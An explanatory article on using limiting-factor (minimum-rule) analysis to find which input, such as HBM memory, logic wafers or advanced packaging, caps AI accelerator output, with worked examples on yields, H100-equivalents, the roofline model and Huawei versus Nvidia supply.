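# Limiting-factor analysis of AI compute: finding the input that caps chip output

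## What a limiting factor is, and what an AI chip is made from

Limiting-factor analysis is a way of estimating how much of a product an industry can make by finding the input that runs out first. It suits products that need inputs in fixed proportions, where more of one input can't make up for a shortage of another. Agricultural chemists worked out the idea in the nineteenth century to explain poor harvests, and economists turned it into a formula in the twentieth. Analysts now apply it to AI chips, also called accelerators, which are the processors companies use to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

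When buyers will take every AI chip on offer, the number of chips made depends on how much of each part suppliers can make. The part that runs out first is the limiting factor, also called the "binding constraint" or "bottleneck". Money and orders for AI chips have been plentiful. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for a single quarter in 2026, up 106% from a year earlier. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the four leading US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) raised their spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. All three makers of the specialised memory that these chips use had effectively sold out.

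### From wafer to server

The word "chip" can mean a bare piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that contains several dies. Accelerator counts are counts of finished packages, so the distinction matters in any calculation that divides one number by another.

Production begins with the logic wafer, a thin round disc of silicon. Nvidia and its American rivals design their chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC prints many copies of the circuit on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into logic dies, which do the calculations. The largest possible logic die is about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia. Designers who want more computing power in one package therefore place several dies side by side, as Nvidia does with two large dies in its Blackwell GPU. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, which can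 ruin it. The share of dies that work is called the yield. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC's best processes, so it depends increasingly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for its logic dies.

Other factories make the memory. A logic die is useful only while data keeps arriving, and ordinary memory on a circuit board cannot deliver it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster because it sits right beside the logic die and connects to it through thousands of tiny wires. Its memory dies are stacked to fit more capacity into the same footprint, and a Blackwell GPU uses eight of these stacks. Three companies supply nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

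Advanced packaging then connects the logic dies to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit the wires densely enough to replace the interposer. A failure at this stage is expensive because the package already contains working logic and memory.

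The packaging company or a specialist test house usually tests the chips, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then assemble them into servers. One large liquid-cooled system from NVIDIA connects 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 of the company's Grace processors. Networking gear, cooling and power are also needed at this stage, and any of them can hold up a data centre, but Epoch AI's component data stop at the finished chip.

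HBM and advanced packaging go almost exclusively to AI, but leading-edge logic wafers also go into phones, PCs and networking chips. The four US designers took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. A designer short of logic could therefore outbid a phone maker, whereas a designer short of HBM had to wait for a new production line. For this reason, Epoch AI judges that logic was the looser constraint in those years, but expects it to tighten as Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

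### The minimum rule

Suppose a chip needs fixed amounts of *n* inputs. Write S for the supply of an input over some period and a for the amount that one finished chip uses. Then

output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ)

Each fraction is a ceiling, meaning the number of chips that one input would allow if every other input were unlimited. Output can't exceed the lowest ceiling. For Blackwell, a is 2 for logic dies and 8 for HBM stacks. With 1,000 good dies, 3,200 stacks and no packaging losses, Nvidia could make 500 GPUs from the dies but only 400 from the memory, so it makes 400. Memory is the limit even though there are more than three times as many stacks as dies, because each GPU needs four times as many stacks as dies.

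The supplies in the formula are flows, measured per month or per quarter, so a machine can count as an input alongside a material. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva (2021), in *Resource competition and technological diversity*, distinguish the resources that a production process consumes from "funds", such as equipment, that the process needs but that don't go into the product. HBM is a resource, while a packaging line is a fund. The line can handle only a limited number of wafers per quarter, and that rate caps output just as the supply of HBM does.

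The reasoning predates the formula. In 1828 the German agronomist Carl Sprengel used it to explain why salt worked as a fertiliser on some fields and did nothing on others. Where salt did nothing, he wrote, either the soil already had enough of it or the crop lacked another substance it needed. A plant that needs 12 substances will not grow at all if one is missing, and will always grow poorly if one is in short supply. An analyst today makes the same diagnosis when more logic wafers have produced no more chips.

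Most people know the principle as Liebig's law of the minimum, after the chemist Justus von Liebig, who published his version in 1855. In *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (1999), the soil scientists van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham reviewed the German originals, found the substance of the law in Sprengel's article, and proposed renaming the law the Sprengel-Liebig law. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* dates Sprengel's proposal to as early as 1826, but the 1826 article that van der Ploeg and colleagues describe attacks the theory that plants live on humus, and they date the law to 1828.

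Liebig's statement has three parts, which match the shape of the formula fairly well. The first is that soil is barren if one necessary constituent is absent, just as output is zero if any S is zero. The second is that yields are directly proportional to the mineral nutrients in the manure, just as output rises in a straight line with the scarce input until it reaches the next ceiling. The third is that adding more minerals to a soil already rich in them achieves nothing, just as output stays flat once some other input has become the minimum.

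The law only approximates how crops grow. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* cites critics who found it deficient for both wild and cultivated plants. It also cites a comparison across eleven sets of growth data in which an additive model, where nutrients can partly make up for one another, predicted better overall. The law fits chips more closely because their inputs are harder to substitute. For example, a Blackwell package has places for eight memory stacks, and spare logic dies can't fill them.

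Economists reached the same rule through Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis, which he began publishing in 1936. His method records what each industry buys from every other industry and expresses each purchase as a ratio to output. *Input-Output Economics* (Leontief, 1951) explains that in car-making, "relatively inflexible engineering considerations" or equally inflexible customs fix these ratios, so a table from one year can be used to estimate the materials that car production will need in another. Leontief also noted that the ratios don't have to come from statistics, since one can ask an ironmaster how much coke goes into a ton of pig iron. For an accelerator, one can read the specifications or take one apart.

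Leontief mostly calculated from demand back to inputs. A 1945 projection based on 1939 ratios showed that a fully employed American economy would need at least 98 million tons of steel ingots in 1950; the mills, at the limit of their capacity, made 96.8 million that year. Limiting-factor analysis runs the other way, from the available inputs to the largest output they permit. Thijs ten Raa's encyclopedia entry *Fixed Coefficients Production Function* gives the formula in this direction and calls the inputs that set the minimum "bottlenecks". It also describes a convenience of the method, which is that a single observation is enough to find every a, by dividing the amount of the input by the output. This works only if the amount is what went into the product. Dividing the amount *available* by output gives too large a figure for any input that was partly idle, which makes that input look fully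 used.

Ten Raa warns that fixed ratios describe whole industries less well than single firms, where managers know how many workers a machine needs. When one input becomes more expensive, firms that use a lot of it shrink and firms that use little of it expand, so the industry substitutes other inputs even though no single firm does. The rule is therefore safest for one chip design and needs more care for world output, because the mix of designs can shift toward those that use less of the scarce input.

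Whether Leontief's rule applies also depends on the length of time considered. *Global supply chains amplify economic costs of future extreme heat risk*, a study of how heat damage spreads between firms, uses the rule because heat strikes over short periods, when suitable replacements for a missing input may not be available. A chip designer is in much the same position within a single quarter, since redesigning a package around different memory takes far longer. Over several years, the designer may be able to substitute some inputs.

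### Slack and shadow price

The minimum gives the output. Two more quantities measure how much of the other inputs is left over and what an extra delivery would be worth. Both come from linear programming, the branch of mathematics that finds the best plan under a set of limits.

In an example from a 2013 MIT OpenCourseWare tutorial, a company makes slingshot kits and stone shields in packs of ten. Its labour is limited to 10 days for gathering stones and 6 days for smoothing them. A pack of kits takes 2 days of gathering and 1 day of smoothing, and earns 30 shekels. A pack of shields takes 3 days of gathering and 2 days of smoothing, and earns 50 shekels. If it makes K packs of kits and S packs of shields, the company maximises 30K + 50S subject to 2K + 3S ≤ 10 and K + 2S ≤ 6. The best plan is two packs of each, which earns 160 shekels and uses all the labour available for both tasks.

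The company also has 5 days of delivery time. Each pack takes one day, and the plan uses 4. The remaining day is slack, the amount of an input left over when output reaches its limit.

Now suppose a volunteer offers one more day of gathering. The best plan becomes four packs of kits and one of shields, for 170 shekels, so the extra day adds 10 shekels. The gain from one more unit of an input, with everything else held fixed, is called the input's shadow price. The shadow price of delivery is zero, as it is for any input with slack, because one day of delivery was already unused.

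Shadow prices hold only over a range. At 11 days of gathering, the new plan has used up the spare delivery day and reached the limit of four packs of kits that customers will buy, so a twelfth day would not bring in another 10 shekels. For an input that is short today, the shadow price gives the value of the next unit and maybe of the next thousand, but it cannot give the value of doubling the supply.

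Several inputs can be scarce at once when a plant makes several products. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* gives the example of an invented chip company with four products and four limited inputs. The most profitable plan makes three of the products and leaves 50 hours of etching time unused, so an extra hour of etching would add nothing to profit. An extra hour of lamination would add $100, an hour of testing $50 and a raw wafer $5. The company uses up all three of these inputs because it can adjust its mix of products.

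With one product and one recipe, there is no mix to adjust, and a single input usually limits output. That input's shadow price, the extra output from one more unit of it, is 1/a chips, where a is the number of units each chip needs. If HBM is the limiting factor for Blackwell, which uses eight stacks per GPU, one more stack adds an eighth of a GPU to output, while one more logic die adds nothing.

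An input's cost is a poor guide to its shadow price. Memory was the largest part of an AI chip's component cost throughout 2024 and 2025, rising from roughly half to about two-thirds, yet packaging was the first major bottleneck of the period, from late 2024 into early 2025. Buyers' willingness to pay extra for an input is a better guide. Once HBM had become the scarce part, major customers reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's expansion, including new production lines and the lithography machines to equip them. It would be odd for customers to do this unless each additional HBM stack let them finish chips for which they already had everything else.

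### An invented chip

In a made-up example, an accelerator maker receives enough logic each quarter for 1.197 million chips, enough packaging capacity for 1.064 million and enough HBM for 0.950 million. Each figure is the supply of an input divided by the amount one chip uses, after allowing for production losses. HBM supports the fewest chips, so it is the limiting factor, and output is 0.950 million chips. Packaging has enough slack for another 114,000 chips, and logic has enough for another 247,000.

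| Change in supply | Logic ceiling (millions) | Packaging ceiling (millions) | HBM ceiling (millions) | Output (millions) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.197 | 1.064 | 0.950 | 0.950 | none |
| 10% more HBM | 1.197 | 1.064 | 1.045 | 1.045 | +10% |
| 20% more HBM | 1.197 | 1.064 | 1.140 | 1.064 | +12% |
| 10% more logic | 1.317 | 1.064 | 0.950 | 0.950 | none |

Ten per cent more HBM raises output by ten per cent, because the new HBM ceiling of 1.045 million chips is still the lowest. Twenty per cent more HBM raises output by only twelve per cent, because there would be enough memory for 1.140 million chips but packaging limits output to 1.064 million. The leftover HBM, enough for 76,000 chips, goes unused. Adding logic alone does not raise output at all.

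With exactly 12% more HBM, the HBM ceiling rises to meet the packaging ceiling. Beyond that point, output rises only if the maker gets more of both. To reach the logic ceiling of 1.197 million chips, the maker would need 26% more HBM than it started with and 12.5% more packaging. A 25% increase in HBM alone would raise output by only 12%, about half of what a reader might expect from knowing only that HBM is the bottleneck. The gap between the lowest ceiling and the next one is therefore worth reporting along with the name of the limiting factor.

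The rule compares levels, but it is easy to compare growth rates by mistake. A course page at Stanford University applies Liebig's law to AI computing by taking the smallest of four annual growth rates: 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 15% for energy and 35% for networking. By this method, energy is the bottleneck and supply grows at 15% a year. According to the page, it is a teaching toy that treats inputs as independent when some are not, such as chips and the power to run them. A more serious problem is that growth rates don't show which inputs are in surplus. If the invented chip's logic supply stays flat while its HBM supply grows by 10%, the smallest growth rate is zero, but output still rises by 10% because there was spare logic. An input that grows slowly from a large surplus may not limit output for years.

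The habit of looking for the one scarce input, relieving it and looking again comes from factory management. Eliyahu Goldratt, who introduced the theory of constraints in his 1984 book *The Goal*, set it out as five focusing steps:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Decide how to get the most out of it as it stands.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision.
4. Elevate the constraint, which means adding capacity.
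5. Once it no longer binds, go back to the first step, and do not let inertia become the new constraint.

In the hypothetical example, the chip maker would first identify HBM as the limiting factor. It would then waste fewer HBM stacks in failed packages, stop ordering more logic dies than it has memory for, and pay for more HBM production. After a 12% gain, packaging would become the limiting factor, and the maker would have to repeat the process for packaging.

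The limiting factor has already changed in this way once in the real industry, but in the opposite order. Packaging was in short supply in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four US designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded capacity and the packaging shortage eased, while HBM supply tightened during 2025. Epoch AI thinks the HBM shortage will likely last through 2027. An estimate of chip output based on packaging capacity alone would have been about right at the start of 2025 but too high by the end of the year.

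## Deciding which output to measure and where the production chain ends

In the invented example, HBM was the limiting factor for one company making one chip design, with output counted in finished packages. The limiting factor may be different if the analyst counts something other than packages, follows production past the packaging plant, or asks about a whole country or the world. The analyst has to make these choices before gathering supply figures, because they determine which figures are needed.

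The choice of unit for measuring output can by itself change which input is the limiting factor. Suppose the maker adds a second version of its chip with half the HBM, and therefore half the memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory. Both versions use the same amount of logic and packaging. If the company makes 836,000 of the full version and 228,000 of the half-memory version, it ships 1.064 million chips and uses up both its HBM and its packaging capacity. Packaging limits the number of chips it can ship. Extra HBM wouldn't raise that number, since the company could already free up HBM by switching more production to the half-memory version. If output is measured in total memory bandwidth instead, the limiting factor is HBM, because extra packaging would only spread the same memory over more chips.

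The choice of unit can affect which input limits output, because companies sell several chip designs at once. With only one design, the unit would make no difference, since converting chips into another unit would multiply the output limit set by each input by the same number.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

A count of packages is the simplest measure of output. Companies and journalists report shipments this way, and every package of a given design uses the same amount of each input. But one chip can do many times the work of another. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million GPUs, so Huawei's output is about a quarter of Nvidia's by package count. In H100-equivalents (H100e), Huawei's output is 0.88 million, or less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The average Huawei chip counts as 0.59 of an H100, an Nvidia GPU that first shipped in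 2022, while the average Nvidia chip counts as 3.9.

Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing the chip's peak arithmetic speed by the H100's. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second (about 2 PFLOPS) in the 8-bit number format FP8. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does 1 PFLOPS in the same format, so it counts as about half an H100e.

Converting chip counts to H100e also changes the measured growth rate. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of TPUs shipped doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100e, because the mix shifted to more powerful chips. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the second quarter.

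Anyone can work out H100e from published specifications, and the unit stays the same from year to year, but it measures only arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 uses the same logic die as the H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as exactly 1 H100e. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the investment firm Wing, puts the H200's throughput on the language model Llama 70B at up to 1.9 times the H100's. Software can matter even more. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the same rack of Nvidia GPUs produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

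Epoch AI has since built a broader unit for inference, which means running a trained model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for running AI agents, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. Part of the gain comes from connecting the GPUs in groups of 72 rather than 8, which gives about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU from the same silicon. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that world capacity grew 4.6× in this unit, compared with 2.6× in 8-bit arithmetic. Such an index depends on which models and tasks its makers chose, however, and someone interested in training would need another one.

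A chip's measured arithmetic output also depends on the number format. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and some chips gain more speed from them than others. In the 4-bit format FP4, Nvidia's B300, which has the same silicon as the GB300, peaks at 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times the Ascend 950DT's 2 PFLOPS. In FP8 the ratio is only about 5, with the B300 worth about 2.5 H100e and the 950DT about 0.5. Huawei's older Ascend 910C cannot process FP8 natively, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS. This overstates the 910C's performance relative to the H100 on FP8 work, because the H100 doubles its speed when it moves from 16 bits to FP8 and the 910C does not.

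### The roofline model

The roofline model helps an analyst judge whether arithmetic or bandwidth is the better unit for a particular kind of work. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, devised it to help programmers find out what was holding their code back. It applies the minimum rule inside a single processor:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

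Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Data found in the processor's small caches doesn't count. A program that does few calculations per byte is memory-bound, which means the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. A program that does many is compute-bound. On a graph, attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the processor's peak, then stays flat. The corner, called the ridge point, is where operations per byte equal the peak speed divided by the memory bandwidth.

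One of the paper's examples is a computer with two-core AMD Opteron processors, which could do 17.6 billion operations per second and read 15 billion bytes per second from memory. A program that did one operation per byte could reach only 15 billion operations per second. With two operations per byte, the memory could support 30 billion, so the processors' peak of 17.6 billion became the limit. AMD's next model had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues point out that only programs with more than one operation per byte could run faster on it.

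The same formula applies to the B300, with 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 and 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, and to the Ascend 950DT, with 2 PFLOPS and 4 TB/s. At 100 operations per byte, the B300's memory supports 8 × 100 = 800 TFLOPS, or 0.8 PFLOPS, 6% of its peak.

| Operations per byte | B300 (PFLOPS) | Ascend 950DT (PFLOPS) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2× |
| 500 | 4 | 2 | 2× |
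| 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 4× |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | 2 | 6.75× |

Up to 500 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the B300 is twice as fast because it has twice the bandwidth. The 950DT reaches its peak at 500. The B300 keeps getting faster until about 1,690, after which it is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT.

Language models do both kinds of work. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of a user's prompt at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or four operations per byte. A chip that serves 25 users at once can use each weight 25 times per read, for 100 operations per byte. Prefill on a 500-token prompt performs 2,000 operations per byte. The true figure for decode is lower, because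 the chip must also read its stored record of each user's conversation. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that the ratio of computing to bandwidth for agents varies substantially with the task and the design of the model.

Huawei has built two chips around this difference. The Ascend 950PR, intended for prefill, has the same logic die as the 950DT but only 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Both chips count as about half an H100e, and both reach 2 PFLOPS at 2,000 operations per byte. But at 100 operations per byte, the 950PR reaches only 0.16 PFLOPS, compared with 0.4 for the 950DT. About half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 are 950PRs, so the total of 0.88 million H100e would overstate their capacity for decode.

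Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make using only Chinese-made HBM, with no stockpiled, smuggled or lower-grade memory. Counted in arithmetic, Huawei's output stays at around 1% of Nvidia's or below through 2028. Counted in bandwidth, it is 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Splitting Nvidia's lead into the amount of HBM each company can use and what its chips do with each gigabyte shows where the difference comes from:

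| Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total arithmetic | nearly 200 | about 100 |
| Total bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

In 2026, Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so Huawei's entire bandwidth deficit comes from a lack of HBM. By 2028, slower chips account for almost as much of its arithmetic deficit as scarce memory does, but scarce memory is still clearly the larger cause of its bandwidth deficit. Nvidia is more than thirty times ahead on either measure, but the choice of measure affects how much Huawei appears to need better chips relative to more memory.

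### Where the chain ends

A packaged chip can't be used until someone installs it in a server and connects the server to power in a data centre. An analysis can stop at any of these stages. Each later stage adds inputs that could limit output, so ending the analysis later can lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged. It can raise the ceiling only while companies are installing chips from stock.

Stopping at the packaged chip, as Epoch AI's component data do, keeps the list of inputs and suppliers short. This boundary suits questions about chip factories or export controls on parts. The analyst still has to decide when to count a chip. Epoch AI counts components when manufacturers use them, even if the chip is still in a warehouse or half finished. Blackwell chips waiting for packaging at the end of the third quarter of 2025 had used logic wafers but no HBM. Component use in a quarter therefore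 won't match that quarter's sales.

If the boundary is the installed server, ordinary processors (CPUs) are also an input. Quartz (2026) reports AMD's view that chatbots needed one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, but that agents are pushing the ratio toward one to one because CPUs have to coordinate the agents' work. AMD sells CPUs and so has an interest in saying this, but if it is right, CPUs could become the limiting input. Suppose the invented maker's customers can buy 400,000 CPUs a quarter. At one CPU to four accelerators, that is enough for 1.6 million accelerators, so HBM still sets the limit at 0.950 million. At one to one, the customers can put only 400,000 accelerators to work, and more HBM would not raise that number.

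The running data centre is the right boundary for measuring how much work AI can do at a given date. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could produce. They added that data-centre construction and other constraints could delay when those chips come online.

Ending the chain at the data centre also lets analysts use the power-capacity figures that companies disclose, as Epoch AI does when it estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers use. Power capacity is a poor substitute for computing power, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI found that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in 2025 while its computing power grew around fourfold. Where power is the scarce input, measuring the work done per unit of power makes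 more sense. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this in a test, described in its *All articles*, that replays the work of real coding agents. The test's main result is "Agents per Megawatt", the number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed for each megawatt.

### Whose output

World totals suit questions about the overall pace of AI, since an HBM stack adds to world supply whoever buys it. But they can mislead when companies can't trade inputs. Suppose the world has two firms making the same chip. The first has enough logic for 700,000 chips and enough memory for 400,000. The second has enough logic for 300,000 and enough memory for 600,000. World totals of both inputs are enough for a million chips, but memory limits the first firm to 400,000 and logic limits the second to 300,000, so they make only 700,000. The minimum taken over world totals is therefore an upper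 limit on output, and actual output can be well below it.

Long-term supply contracts can divide inputs in this way. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, leaving 48% for all other chip designers. For one of those designers, the S in the minimum rule is the amount its suppliers will deliver to it. A company can also increase its computing power faster than the world as a whole by outbidding others. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled.

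Export controls can leave a company short of something that is plentiful elsewhere. The big US designers could have outbid phone makers for more leading-edge logic in 2024 and 2025, but Huawei couldn't legally bid for it. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei got around the controls by buying roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Huawei would have had little reason to do this if SMIC could have met its needs. After HBM came under controls soon afterwards, higher output at SK Hynix or Samsung could let Nvidia make more chips, but it could help Huawei only through smuggling.

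The controls also complicate estimates of slack. Epoch AI tracks four US designers and groups the rest of the world's supply as "Other", which rose to about 38% of all HBM in the fourth quarter of 2024. The rise fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before the controls began. If so, the US designers could not have used that HBM, but an analyst looking only at those four designers might have counted the whole "Other" share as spare.

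An analyst studying a country has to choose whether to count the chips its companies design, its factories make or its data centres receive. A country that can import finished chips can have far more computing power than its own factories could supply. The United States relies on TSMC for logic and mainly on foreign companies for HBM, yet Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there, against about 10% to China. An estimate of China's computing power has to include Huawei's production, chips from other Chinese designers and any chips that Chinese companies import.

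## Working out how much of each input one chip uses

After choosing the output and the boundary, the analyst needs to find *a* in the minimum rule, the amount of each input that one finished chip uses. In the Blackwell example, *a* came from the design, which has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Supply figures rarely come in those units, since TSMC sells logic by the wafer and analysts quote packaging capacity in wafers per month. Some dies and packages also fail, so making a million working chips takes enough parts for more than a million.

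Epoch AI deals with both problems in three formulas, which convert a number of finished chips into the inputs behind them:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM = chips × memory per chip ÷ packaging yield

"Dies per wafer" is the number of dies that fit on one logic wafer, including those that turn out not to work. If each chip needs two dies, the analyst has to halve this number. Epoch AI's "dies per wafer" for a two-die chip is already halved, so it counts pairs of dies. Die yield is the share of dies that pass testing.

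A packaging wafer is a separate disc, also 300 mm across, on which TSMC builds the packages. "Packages per wafer" is the number that fit on it, and packaging yield is the share of them that work.

Memory per chip can be measured in stacks or gigabytes. Epoch AI converts gigabytes to dollars because its estimate of world HBM supply is in dollars, so it also has to assume a price per gigabyte. For the B200, a Blackwell GPU with 192 GB of HBM, it assumes $14 to $17 per gigabyte, which puts the memory in one chip at $2,688 to $3,264. Supply figures in gigabytes or stacks, where they exist, avoid this uncertainty.

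### The invented chip's use of each input

Suppose the invented chip has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Each logic wafer has 60 die sites, and 70% of the dies work. Each packaging wafer holds 16 packages, and 95% of them work.

| Input | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 × 0.95 | 19.95 chips per logic wafer |
| Packaging | 16 × 0.95 | 15.2 chips per packaging wafer |
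| HBM | 8 ÷ 0.95 | 8.42 stacks per chip |

A logic wafer yields 42 good dies, which make 21 pairs, and about one pair in 20 is lost in packaging. The logic and packaging results are in chips per wafer, so *a* is one divided by each result, or about 0.050 logic wafers and 0.066 packaging wafers per chip. Multiplying chips per wafer by the wafers the maker receives each quarter gives ceilings of 1.197 million chips for logic and 1.064 million for packaging. For HBM, the maker divides its stacks by 8.42 per chip to get a ceiling of 0.950 million chips.

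### Why a failed package wastes good parts

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because the contents of a failed package are lost. Epoch AI assumes that nobody can recover the logic dies or HBM stacks from a B200 package that fails its test. If the invented maker starts 100 packages, it puts in 200 good dies and 800 stacks. Five packages fail, wasting 10 good dies and 40 stacks. The 95 working chips therefore use 800 stacks, or 8.42 each.

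The loss grows quickly as packaging yield falls. Epoch AI puts the B200's packaging yield between 65% and 95%. Each finished GPU uses 8.4 stacks at 95% yield and 12.3 at 65%, about 46% more.

The amount of an input used per working chip includes only losses that occur after the input joins the product. Losses of logic dies depend on both die yield and packaging yield, while losses of finished HBM stacks depend only on packaging yield. Epoch AI applies neither yield to the B200's circuit board and power parts, because the manufacturer adds them after the package has passed its test.

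Manufacturers test dies before packaging to keep bad ones from ruining good parts. If the invented maker skipped this test, both dies would work in 49% of packages (0.7 × 0.7). Before counting any packaging failures, it would use about four die sites per chip instead of 2.9, and 16 stacks instead of eight. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips with several dies, multiplies the yields of successive steps for a conventional single-die chip but states that simple multiplication doesn't work for a multi-chip system. The analyst therefore has to know which parts the factory tests and when.

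Some defective dies also pass testing and go into packages. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) accounts for this with a term for test accuracy. If 2% of the dies that passed the invented maker's tests were defective, about 4% of its packages would contain at least one.

The same model calculates packaging yield by multiplying the yield of bonding the dies to the interposer by the yield of bonding the interposer to the base beneath it. Packages with more parts are more likely to fail. If each part has a 99.5% chance of attaching properly, 95% of packages with two logic dies and eight stacks would work. TSMC plans to produce a package in 2028 with about 10 large dies and 20 stacks. At the same 99.5% per part, only 86% of those packages would work, and each failure would destroy three times as many parts.

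### Die area and yield

Because larger dies have lower yields, a large die costs more of a wafer than its area suggests. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per square millimetre, A is the die's area and e is about 2.718. This is the Poisson model, named after the probability distribution for random, independent events.

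Epoch AI works through an example with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, then e^(−137D) = 0.70, so D = 0.0026 defects per mm², or one defect per 384 mm². At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die from the same factory would contain 2.08 defects on average, and the yield would be e^(−2.08), or about 12%.

To turn this into good dies per wafer, the analyst also needs the number of die sites. A common approximation is

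die sites = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the usable diameter of the wafer. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI assumes that 3 mm at the edge is unusable, so d is 294 mm. With the Kirin example's defect density, the two formulas give:

| Die area (mm²) | Die sites per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
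| 137 | 440 | 70% | 308 |
| 400 | 137 | 35% | 48 |
| 665 | 77 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 | 62 | 12% | 8 |

The smallest die is about a sixth the size of the largest, but a wafer produces 40 times as many good dies of the smallest size. Epoch AI's own figure is 30 times, which is roughly what area and yield give if the waste at the wafer's edge is ignored.

The middle rows match two Huawei designs. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get better yields from SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. At the defect density in the table, the smaller dies would raise output from 7 pairs of good dies per wafer to 24. The 70% is an assumption, so SMIC's true defect density may be quite different.

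Defect density differs between factories, so each needs its own estimate. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 60% of the B200's 800 mm² dies work. By the same formula, TSMC's process would have one defect per 1,570 mm², about a quarter of the density in the Kirin example.

Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than a random scatter would. *Chiplet Actuary* uses a formula that allows for this:

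yield = (1 + D × A ÷ c)^(−c)

The smaller the cluster parameter c, the more the defects bunch together. With c set at 3 for illustration, a 70% yield at 137 mm² implies 19% at 800 mm², rather than 12%. The analyst fitted both models to the same yield at 137 mm², but their estimates diverge as the area grows, so it is risky to estimate a large die's yield from a small one's. Both models also treat every defect as fatal, although designers can often save a die by switching off the damaged part.

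### Memory per chip across generations

Nvidia's recent GPUs show how quickly *a* can change. The H100 has one logic die and 80 GB of HBM. The H200 has the same die with 141 GB, and the B300 has two dies with 288 GB. The table shows how many finished GPUs a million gigabytes of HBM would support, assuming a 95% packaging yield.

| GPU | Logic dies | HBM (GB) | GPUs per million GB |
|---|---|---|---|
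| H100 | 1 | 80 | 11,900 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 | 6,700 |
| B200 | 2 | 192 | 4,900 |
| B300 | 2 | 288 | 3,300 |

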